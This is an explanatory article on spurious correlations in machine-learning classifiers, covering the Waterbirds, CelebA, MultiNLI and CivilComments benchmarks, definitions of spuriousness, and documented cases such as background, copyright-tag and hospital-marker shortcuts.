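# Spurious correlations in image and text classifiers, and how they are corrected by editing learned representations

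## Classifiers, representations and accuracy by group

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "waterbird" or "landbird", or an online comment "toxic" or "non-toxic". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them by collecting examples labelled with the correct class and running an optimisation procedure that finds a rule fitting those labels. The rule can use any feature that separates the classes in the examples. If nearly every waterbird in the examples sits on water, the water separates the classes almost as well as the bird does, and the trained network may rely on it.

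A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class, though researchers disagree about exactly which correlations to call "spurious". In photos of birds, for example, the background can be a spurious cue, while the bird itself is the core feature. A network that relies on the cue tends to fail when the cue does not match the class, as with a duck standing in a forest. Proposed remedies range from rebalancing the training data to editing the network's learned representations, and much of the work on them uses the same technical tools and the same four datasets.

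### Standard training

In supervised classification the training set consists of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input with its label. The network has a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function ℓ measures how bad the network's answer is on a given pair. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class, so a confident mistake costs a lot and a confident correct answer costs almost nothing. Standard training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

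θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Training a classifier to minimise its average loss on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In practice, the computer takes a small batch of examples, computes their loss, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data. Developers hold back some examples as a validation set, which they use to choose settings such as the length of training, and others as a test set for the final measurement.

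Every example has the same weight, 1/n, in the formula. A kind of example that makes up 1% of the data therefore gets 1% of the weight, however badly the network does on it.

Training rarely starts from random parameters. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, followed the common practice of starting from pretrained networks. For images they used ResNet-50, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and for text they used BERT, a language model pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. They then continued training each network on its new task, which is called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned network therefore has features that it did not have to learn from the task's own data.

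### The representation and the last layer

A network computes its answer in layers, and for a classifier it helps to cut the stack just before the end. Everything up to the cut is a complicated function f that turns the input x into a vector z = f(x) of d numbers. That vector is the representation (many papers say "embedding" or "features"). In ResNet-50 it has 2,048 numbers. What remains after the cut is the last layer, which is linear. For each class k it holds a vector of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and it computes the class score

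sₖ(x) = wₖ · z + bₖ

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Papers often call these scores logits. With only two classes a single score is enough, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

p(waterbird) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z + b))

A positive score then means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird".

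Because the score is a sum, contributions from different features can cancel. Suppose the entries of z that respond to a duck's body add 2 to the score and the entries that respond to the trees behind it subtract 3. The total is −1, so the probability of "waterbird" is 0.27 and the classifier answers "landbird". The wrong answer alone is not enough to tell whether the fault is in f or w. f may have encoded the duck too weakly, in which case the representation needs work. Or f may have encoded the duck well but w gave too much weight to the trees, in which case a new last layer would be enough.

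### Linear probes

To find out what a representation contains, researchers fit a linear probe. They freeze the network, run a set of inputs through it, store the vector z for each one, and then train a small linear classifier to predict some property of the input from z alone. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, describe the usual form, a logistic regression. For the background of a bird photograph it reads

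p(water background) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · z + c))

and fitting changes only v and c. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs outside its own training data, a linear rule can read that property from the representation. The probe has the same form as the last layer, so whatever it can read, some last layer could use. Whether the network's actual last layer does use it is a separate matter, and a probe's accuracy cannot settle it.

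The data for the probe also need care. If 95% of the birds in a collection appear on their usual background, a probe for the background could reach 95% accuracy by detecting only the type of bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) guarded against the reverse problem when they looked for core features in trained networks. They fitted their probe on data in which every combination of cue and core feature was equally common, so that the probe could not use the cue to predict the core feature.

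### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a classifier's dependence on a cue, because the examples that would expose it are rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore split the data by both class and cue. If the label y has |Y| possible values and the cue a has |A|, there are |A| × |Y| groups, one for each pair (a, y). For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. A group label is an annotation that records which group an example belongs to.

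Write n(g) for the number of examples in group g and acc(g) for the accuracy on it. Then

average accuracy = Σ (n(g)/n) · acc(g), summed over all groups

worst-group accuracy = the smallest acc(g)

The average loss in standard training is likewise an average of the group losses, weighted by the same shares n(g)/n. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the shares, so a group of 56 images counts as much as a group of 3,498. Measuring it requires someone to identify the cue in advance, so a classifier can score well and still rely on another cue that no one annotated.

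### Waterbirds, worked through

Those two group sizes come from Waterbirds, a dataset Sagawa and colleagues built to study dependence on backgrounds. They started with the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which provides the species and a pixel-level outline of the bird in each photograph. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbirds", and all other species as "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from the Places dataset, using oceans or natural lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo or broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set, they put 95% of each class on the matching background and 5% on the other.

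| Training images | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

A rule that labels every bird on a land background a landbird and every bird on a water background a waterbird gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, without using any information about the bird. It is right on every image in the majority groups and wrong on all 240 in the minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Networks with standard training fall between this rule and a classifier that recognizes the birds themselves. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' runs, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

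Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network could misclassify every one of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Their background is also more misleading than that of landbirds on water, because 98.4% of the training images with a land background show landbirds, while 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so a program that always answered "landbird" would be right on 76.8% of the images. Low accuracy on waterbirds in a forest may therefore be due partly to the rarity of waterbirds and only partly to the forest. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues emphasized this class imbalance, which makes it harder to treat worst-group accuracy as a pure measure of dependence on the cue.

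Several papers swap the counts for waterbirds and landbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues list 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues make the same mistake in their table, as does *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025). Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. The other counts follow from their 95% rule. If 56 is 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds and about 3,700 landbirds, and 5% of the landbirds is about 184. The swap does not change the 95.0%, since the majority groups still total 4,555, but it reverses the class balance and makes the wrong group appear rarest.

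Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets have half of the birds in each class on land and half on water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives their sizes as 1,199 and 5,794 images. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the sets because the small groups would otherwise contain too few images to estimate accuracy reliably. At the training proportions, a validation set of 1,199 images would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single error would shift that group's accuracy by about seven percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that a real project would probably have a skewed validation set, which would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

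The balanced test set also affects what "average accuracy" means. The background-only rule would classify about half of the test images correctly. But Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy of each group on the test set and then weight the groups by their shares in the training set, where most birds appear on their usual backgrounds. With this weighting, the same rule again scores 95.0%.

### Three benchmarks with natural correlations

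Waterbirds is artificial in that its makers set the strength of the correlation between birds and scenery. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) calls it "semi-synthetic", which is apt, since the birds and the scenery come from real photographs. In the other three standard benchmarks, the spurious cue was already in the data.

| Benchmark | Class to predict | Spurious cue | Rarest training group | Source of the data |
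|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Sex of the person | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) | Photographs of celebrities |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | Entailment with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 (0.7%) | Sentence pairs from crowd workers |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic | Mention of an identity group | Toxic without a mention: 12,731 of 269,038 (4.7%) | Comments from online forums |

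CelebA differs from Waterbirds more than their shared format suggests. Blond women are 14% of the training images, but women without blond hair are 44%, so a rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time. Labeling every image "not blond" would be right 85% of the time. In the counts of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 24.2% of the women are blond but only 2.0% of the men, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is weak evidence either way. Blond men are therefore the group at risk of being misclassified.

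Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Negation is correlated with contradiction because the crowd workers who produced the data often wrote a contradiction by adding "no" or "never". Sagawa and colleagues counted an example as containing negation if "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" appeared in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the examples with such a word and 30% of the rest. In the rarest group, the second sentence contains negation but follows from the first. In one such pair, the first sentence puts the cost of the postal service in 1988 at about $36, and the second says it cost citizens almost nothing.

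Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word. A rule that answered "contradiction" whenever it found one and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 38% of the pairs, hardly better than the 33% from always giving the same answer. To do well on MultiNLI, a network has to learn a good deal else about sentences, whether or not it relies on negation. Researchers can't make new examples of the rare group by pasting parts together, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it again, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, to make the rare group large enough to measure. The validation set has 613 examples from that group.

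CivilComments has the weakest cue of the four. Of the comments that mention an identity group, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of other comments. A classifier that relies on these mentions can miss toxic comments that don't mention an identity group and flag harmless ones that do. The training set has 90,337 harmless comments that mention an identity group, a third of the total, so even a large group of examples can be at risk of misclassification.

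The grouping also varies. The annotations cover eight identities (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim, other religion). For training, researchers often merge them into one yes-or-no attribute, which gives the four groups behind the figures above. For evaluation, Kirichenko and colleagues followed the protocol of WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data. The protocol pairs each identity with "toxic" and with "non-toxic" to form 16 groups. These groups overlap, since a comment about Muslim women belongs to two of them, and they exclude comments that mention no identity. Accuracy on the worst of the four merged groups is therefore a different measurement from accuracy on the worst of the 16, and a worst-group figure for CivilComments is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which set of groups was used.

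## What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers agree that a forest background is a spurious cue for identifying a duck, but they give different reasons, which lead them to disagree about harder examples. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. In most of the others, the objection was to what the correlation does in practice: it fails on new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), using it causes harm (80), or a person would not use it (53). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

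### Association without a causal link

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other. It may be a coincidence of the sample, or a third variable may cause both. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, but changing the tide would not change the light. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, traces this usage to a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, uses the same definition.

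Some researchers drop the causal condition. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, counts a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated whenever

P(y | a) ≠ P(y)

In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of all images show waterbirds, but only 1.6% of images with a land background do, so the background is correlated with the label. A duck's bill would be too, because it also changes the probability of "waterbird". Comparing probabilities this way can identify candidates for spurious features, but someone still has to decide which of them define the class. A trained network may use only some of the correlations in its data, so it does not necessarily rely on every candidate.

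One difficulty with the causal condition is that the label can cause the cue. Ducks are on water partly because they are ducks, and the makers of Waterbirds chose each image's background according to its label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) counts such "label-generated" cues as spurious, along with cues that arise from confounding and selection. Confounding means that an unobserved common cause affects both cue and label. Selection means that an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among films in general.

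### Invariance when only the cue changes

Another approach is to ask what would happen if the cue changed and everything else stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues write Z for the cue and X(z) for the input we would have seen if Z had been z. They call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases with probability zero. A bird classifier that meets this condition gives the same answer for the same duck on a lake and in a forest.

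Counterfactual invariance requires a classifier's prediction to stay the same when an attribute z of the input changes. This is sensible only if the true label would also stay the same, and Eisenstein applies the term to the label itself. A photo of a duck still shows a duck if the background changes, so the label is invariant to the background even if a classifier's prediction is not. In practice nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′), the versions of one input with different values of the attribute, so testers approximate the pair by editing an input. For instance, they replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" and check whether the predicted sentiment changes.

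Holstege and colleagues build a similar idea into a probability model. They divide the input into x_mt, the features for the main task (the pixels of the bird), and x_sp, the spurious features (the pixels of the background). Each part has its own label, y_mt for the type of bird and y_sp for the type of background. The joint density is then

p(y_mt | x_mt) · p(y_sp | x_sp) · p(x_mt, x_sp)

The bird's pixels determine the bird's label, and the background's pixels determine the background's label. The two labels are related only because certain birds and backgrounds often appear together. Once the bird's pixels are known, the background adds no information about the type of bird.

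This assumes that the input divides cleanly into two parts and that the main-task part contains everything relevant to the label. A sharp photograph of a duck on a lake fits both assumptions well enough. If the photograph is blurred, the lake would still help a person guess what the bird is, so the second assumption fails.

### Stability across environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. To identify such correlations, they compare data from several "environments", such as different countries or measuring conditions. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and pasture varies, so a classifier should discard it. Developers usually shuffle such data together, which hides the variation.

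They also give a numerical example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ has a coefficient of 1, whatever σ² is. The best linear prediction from X₂ has a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in an environment with σ² = 10 and 0.976 in one with σ² = 20. If a spurious variable is one whose coefficient changes between environments, X₂ is spurious, even though Y causes it and it predicts Y far better than X₁ does. Its mean squared error is below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for X₁. But in a new environment where something other than Y sets X₂ to a million, a prediction based on X₂ would be useless.

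The test works only if the strength of the spurious correlation differs between the collected environments. If cows stood on grass in 90% of the photographs from both countries, comparing them would not show that grass is spurious. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues based on this idea selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments. Bell and Wang add that no classifier can generalise to every possible distribution, yet researchers rarely specify which ones they mean. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) does specify a reference point, the broad data used to pretrain a language model. It calls a factor spurious if the factor was independent of the task in that data and became correlated with the task in the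 narrower fine-tuning data.

### The designer's decision

Veitch and colleagues treat the problem formally but leave the analyst to judge whether a given dependence is spurious. Using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion, for example, may be reasonable in one application and not in another. Bell and Wang go further and argue that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data. They point to an ImageNet photograph, labelled "tench" (a kind of fish), of a person holding up their catch. ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. If the class were "fishing trophies", the hands around the fish would be a core feature.

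This conflicts less with the formal definitions than it appears to, because each of them requires the same decision. Someone must choose Z before testing for invariance, or the environments before testing for stability.

### Habitat, negation and a patient's sex

Outside the Waterbirds dataset, a bird at a lake is more likely to be a duck. The background is still spurious by the invariance test, since moving the duck would not change its species. But a spurious correlation can be useful, and Bell and Wang note that a model predicting tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. If a bird is too blurred to recognise, guessing "waterbird" from a water background would be right 85% of the time at the Waterbirds training proportions, but the background would not help on the balanced test set. Someone counting birds at familiar lakes might therefore want the classifier to use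 the background, while someone looking for seabirds that a storm has blown inland would not.

Negation is harder, because the word is part of what the sentence means. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use the pair "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and "The differential will not grow". The second sentence contradicts the first, and without "not" it would no longer do so. Yet many sentences containing "not" contradict nothing. To separate these two facts, Joshi and colleagues define a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) for a feature xᵢ and a label y, with the rest of the input, x₋ᵢ, held fixed:

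PN = p(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y)

PS = p(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y)

Here Y(…) is the label the example would have after the change in brackets. PN is the chance that replacing the feature would remove the label, among examples that have both. PS is the chance that inserting the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Averaging PN and PS over contexts gives one value of each for the feature, and the feature's spuriousness is 1 − PS.

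A director's name in a film review has low PN and low PS, so it is irrelevant to the sentiment and a good classifier should ignore it. "Not" has high PN and low PS, so a good classifier has to use it together with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious but concede that their definition may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any word. *Probing the Probes* (2025) treats a feature as spurious when it is predictive but not causally necessary, which would exclude "not". The stability test would count negation as spurious, because it is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text produced under more natural conditions, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). The factorisation above does not fit the "not" example, because the main-task label depends directly on that word.

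The distinction also affects how to test a classifier. Swapping one director's name for another should not change the prediction, but removing "not" often should, so a changed prediction does not by itself show a fault. Testers can instead compare examples that share the feature but have different labels, though these examples will also differ in other ways. Joshi and colleagues did this with word overlap, another feature that is often necessary but never sufficient by itself. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and tested it on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence does not entail the second. It classified 93.6% of such pairs correctly in MultiNLI's development data and 56.2% in HANS, a challenge set built for this purpose. The HANS pairs require grammatical knowledge that MultiNLI rarely requires, so the low score may partly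 reflect unfamiliar grammar.

A patient's sex can be a genuine risk factor for a disease. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so the statistical definition gives no reason to reject sex as a cue. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises developers to flag variables that are clinically implausible causes of the outcome but occur with it because of workflow or equipment. For breast cancer, that check would flag the make of a scanner but not the patient's sex. But the way researchers assemble a dataset can also create a correlation between a patient's characteristics and the label. In *SpurBreast*, Won (2025) deliberately split breast MRI scans so that ethnicity correlated with the tumour label.

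A classifier may need to ignore even a real risk factor. A doctor who already takes the patient's sex into account may want a classifier that judges only the scan, so that sex isn't counted twice. Veitch and colleagues show that the statistical consequences of invariance to sex depend on the direction of causation. If the disease causes the features of the scan, an invariant classifier must flag equal shares of sick men and sick women, and equal shares of healthy men and healthy women. If the input causes the label, as risk factors cause a disease, and there is no selection, it must flag equal shares of all men and all women. If a disease affects 10% of men and 2% of women, a perfect classifier would flag 10% of men and 2% of women, which meets the first condition but violates the second. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether either condition is the right standard of fairness.

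### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed the much broader rule that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label, so that p(y | xᵢ) is uniform for every word xᵢ. Even "amazing" should carry no information about a review's sentiment, because it can appear in negated or sarcastic sentences. They accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels, but they want to test whether a machine understands how words combine.

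They then modelled how human bias creates correlations. A person draws an example from an unbiased source, and if it has feature xᵢ with the "wrong" one of two labels, rejects it with probability rᵢ and draws again. The proportion of examples with the feature that carry the other label becomes

p(y | xᵢ) = 1/(2 − rᵢ)

which is 0.5 without bias and 0.67 when rᵢ is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this number unchanged and makes the deviation easier to detect. To find such deviations, Gardner and colleagues used the statistic

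z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of a label among n occurrences of a word and p₀ is the share expected without bias. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels, p₀ is ⅓. A word with p̂ = 0.36 has a z of 0.6 after 100 occurrences and 5.7 after 10,000, which is significant even after correcting for the 28,000 words in the vocabulary. Very common words such as "for" and "to" were among the strongest deviations. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model single words as input, high-z words raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than low-z words did.

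Eisenstein replied that neither this rule nor the causal one implies the other. In his toy grammar, every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza was amazing". Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Pizza appears with positive sentiment with probability (1 + α)/4 and with negative sentiment with probability (1 − α)/4, and these probabilities are swapped for sushi. With α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so the subject helps predict sentiment. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence would not change its sentiment.

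Suppose instead that reviewers like pizza and sushi equally (α = 0), and that half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negated verb. The subject and the verb phrase then carry no information about the sentiment. Neither does "delicious", which appears equally often in positive sentences ("was delicious") and negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). Yet changing it to "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment. This dataset satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule, even though the label depends on the adjective in every sentence.

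All three parts of the sentence are uninformative only if α = 0 and negation is balanced in exactly this way. Larger grammars need more such coincidences, so almost every word in real text will correlate with some label. Eisenstein concluded that a spurious cue must correlate with the label, but that correlation alone is not enough, and that only knowledge of the task can identify the correlations that matter. That seems right for building reliable classifiers. Gardner and colleagues' rule is better suited to designing difficult tests, though they noted exceptions even there. For example, an "of …" phrase after "have" almost never attaches to the verb, and this correlation reflects grammar. Neither criterion explains why many researchers object to a classifier learning that "wasn't" is negative but not to its learning that "delicious" is positive.

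### Related problems

Class imbalance is a difference in the number of examples per class, regardless of the cue. A dataset with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds has no class imbalance, but it has a spurious correlation if 95% of each class appears on the matching background. If it instead had nine times as many landbirds, with both classes split evenly between land and water backgrounds, it would be imbalanced without a spurious correlation. The two problems often occur together, as in the Waterbirds dataset.

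Data leakage means that training or evaluation uses information that would not be available in real use. For example, the training set may contain copies of test images, or a hospital record may list the treatment for the disease to be diagnosed. The treatment resembles a label-generated cue, but it would be missing when the classifier is used for diagnosis. A spurious cue such as a background is still present in use, but its relation to the label changes.

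A network that overfits to noise has learned accidental features of its particular training examples, so its accuracy drops on new examples from the same source. Relying on a spurious cue usually causes no such drop. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test sets often contain the same cue as the training set, so accuracy stays high until the classifier is tested on different data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) conflates the two when it warns that complex models can "overfit spurious correlations". They do overlap in small samples, where a correlation may be pure chance. A network can also do both, using the cue for most examples and memorising the few exceptions.

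Spurious cues occur in ordinary data, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a particular network fail. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that networks' preference for simple features can leave them vulnerable to both.

### Other names for the problem

Delzer and Bender complain that several research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own work. The term "shortcut learning" emphasizes the rule a network learns, which works on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Researchers who inspect which parts of an input a network uses often call the failure the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. This term emphasizes right answers reached for the wrong reasons.

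"Simplicity bias" is the tendency of networks to rely on simple patterns, such as a background, over complex ones, such as an animal's shape, even when both predict the label equally well. It is a possible cause of reliance on spurious correlations. "Group robustness" describes an outcome, consistent accuracy across groups, and is usually measured by worst-group accuracy. A classifier can lack group robustness for reasons unrelated to any spurious cue, for instance because one group's examples are harder to classify.

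## Documented cases in images and text

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse Clever Hans could no longer answer when he could not see his questioner's face. Researchers test classifiers in much the same way, by removing the suspected cue, or adding it where it does not belong, and checking whether the prediction changes. The best-documented cues come from four sources: the scene around an object, the data collection method, surface form such as texture or wording, and social attributes of the people in the data.

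### Context around the object

Objects in photographs tend to appear in typical places, so a network can guess the object from the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this on ImageNet in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted some of the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made versions of them with the object hidden or pasted onto another background.

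Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Scenery accounted for only part of this accuracy. A network trained on objects against plain black scored about 23% on the background-only images, probably because the outline of the covered area revealed the object's size.

These results show that backgrounds are informative, but not that ordinary networks use them. To test whether they do, Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds to make two sets of images. Each background came from another image of the object's own class in one set, and from an image of a random class in the other. Accuracy differed between the sets by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes alone.

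The images with a same-class background serve as a baseline because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. The most accurate of the ImageNet networks classified 96.8% of the unedited images correctly, 85.4% of those with a same-class background and 77.6% of those with a random background. Measured against the same-class images, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. Measured against the unedited images, the drop would have been 19.2 points, which includes the effect of cutting and pasting.

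Xiao and colleagues also found that a network trained on the nine classes classified about 35% of the images correctly with their original background but incorrectly with a random one. They counted these images as requiring the background, though the network may have failed on some of them because of the pasting or because the new background was actively misleading. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. They searched for the worst background for each object, so this figure is not an error rate to expect in ordinary use.

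More accurate networks were better at classifying from the background alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background misled them. It is unclear why the ImageNet-trained networks depended less on backgrounds. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

An older kind of classifier relied on context much more heavily. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the classifier's score f(x) among the pixels so that

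Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

where Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. Plotted over the image, these values form a heatmap. For boats, most of the positive relevance fell on the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a shipwreck on dry land, the classifier answered "aeroplane".

The most familiar example of a background cue is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, which Delzer and Bender list among the popular cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained the classifier to have this fault. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to test whether people would notice the fault when given an explanation of the predictions. The example therefore illustrates the fault but is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

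### Artefacts of data collection

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images. About a fifth of its horse images carry a copyright tag near the bottom left corner, which had gone unnoticed for years. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for "horse" were brightest over the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that editing the tag out of a horse picture stopped the classifier from detecting a horse, and that pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow made the classifier detect one.

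The deep network in the same experiment did not use the tag, although writers sometimes cite this case as a failure of deep learning. The two classifiers had similar scores on ordinary tests. Average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse images above the others, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit the network's avoidance of the tag to its pretraining on ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset. The network was also fine-tuned on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC rather than the 2007 one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model type.

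The deep network had instead learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled out the edges by repeating the border pixels, which produced mostly plain blue strips in aeroplane images. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. People checking heatmaps by eye had missed the problem, and it was found only when a program clustered the heatmaps by similarity.

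In medical images, the spurious cue can be the hospital where the image was taken. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, which is 0.5 by chance.

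| Test images | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the combined images, much higher than on those of either hospital alone. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same combined set. Training on both hospitals' images did not clearly improve results within either hospital, compared with the 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH scored by networks trained on one hospital alone. Much of the network's combined score therefore came from identifying which hospital an image came from.

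A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left and right. Retellings often present such markers as the whole explanation, but cropping out the token would have left most of the identifying information in place.

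Zech and colleagues tested whether unequal disease rates caused the reliance by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients at Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The rise at the training hospitals is well established, but the drop at Indiana is less certain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

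Skin-lesion photographs contain a more visible artefact. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, studied a collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration in which about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones include a coloured patch. They trained one network on all the images and another on only those without patches. On patch-free test images the two had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88, and on the full test set both scored 0.93. These scores barely reflect the danger of relying on the patches, because the data contain no malignant lesions with patches, the group that would be harmed. Worst-group accuracy cannot cover that group unless someone creates the missing images.

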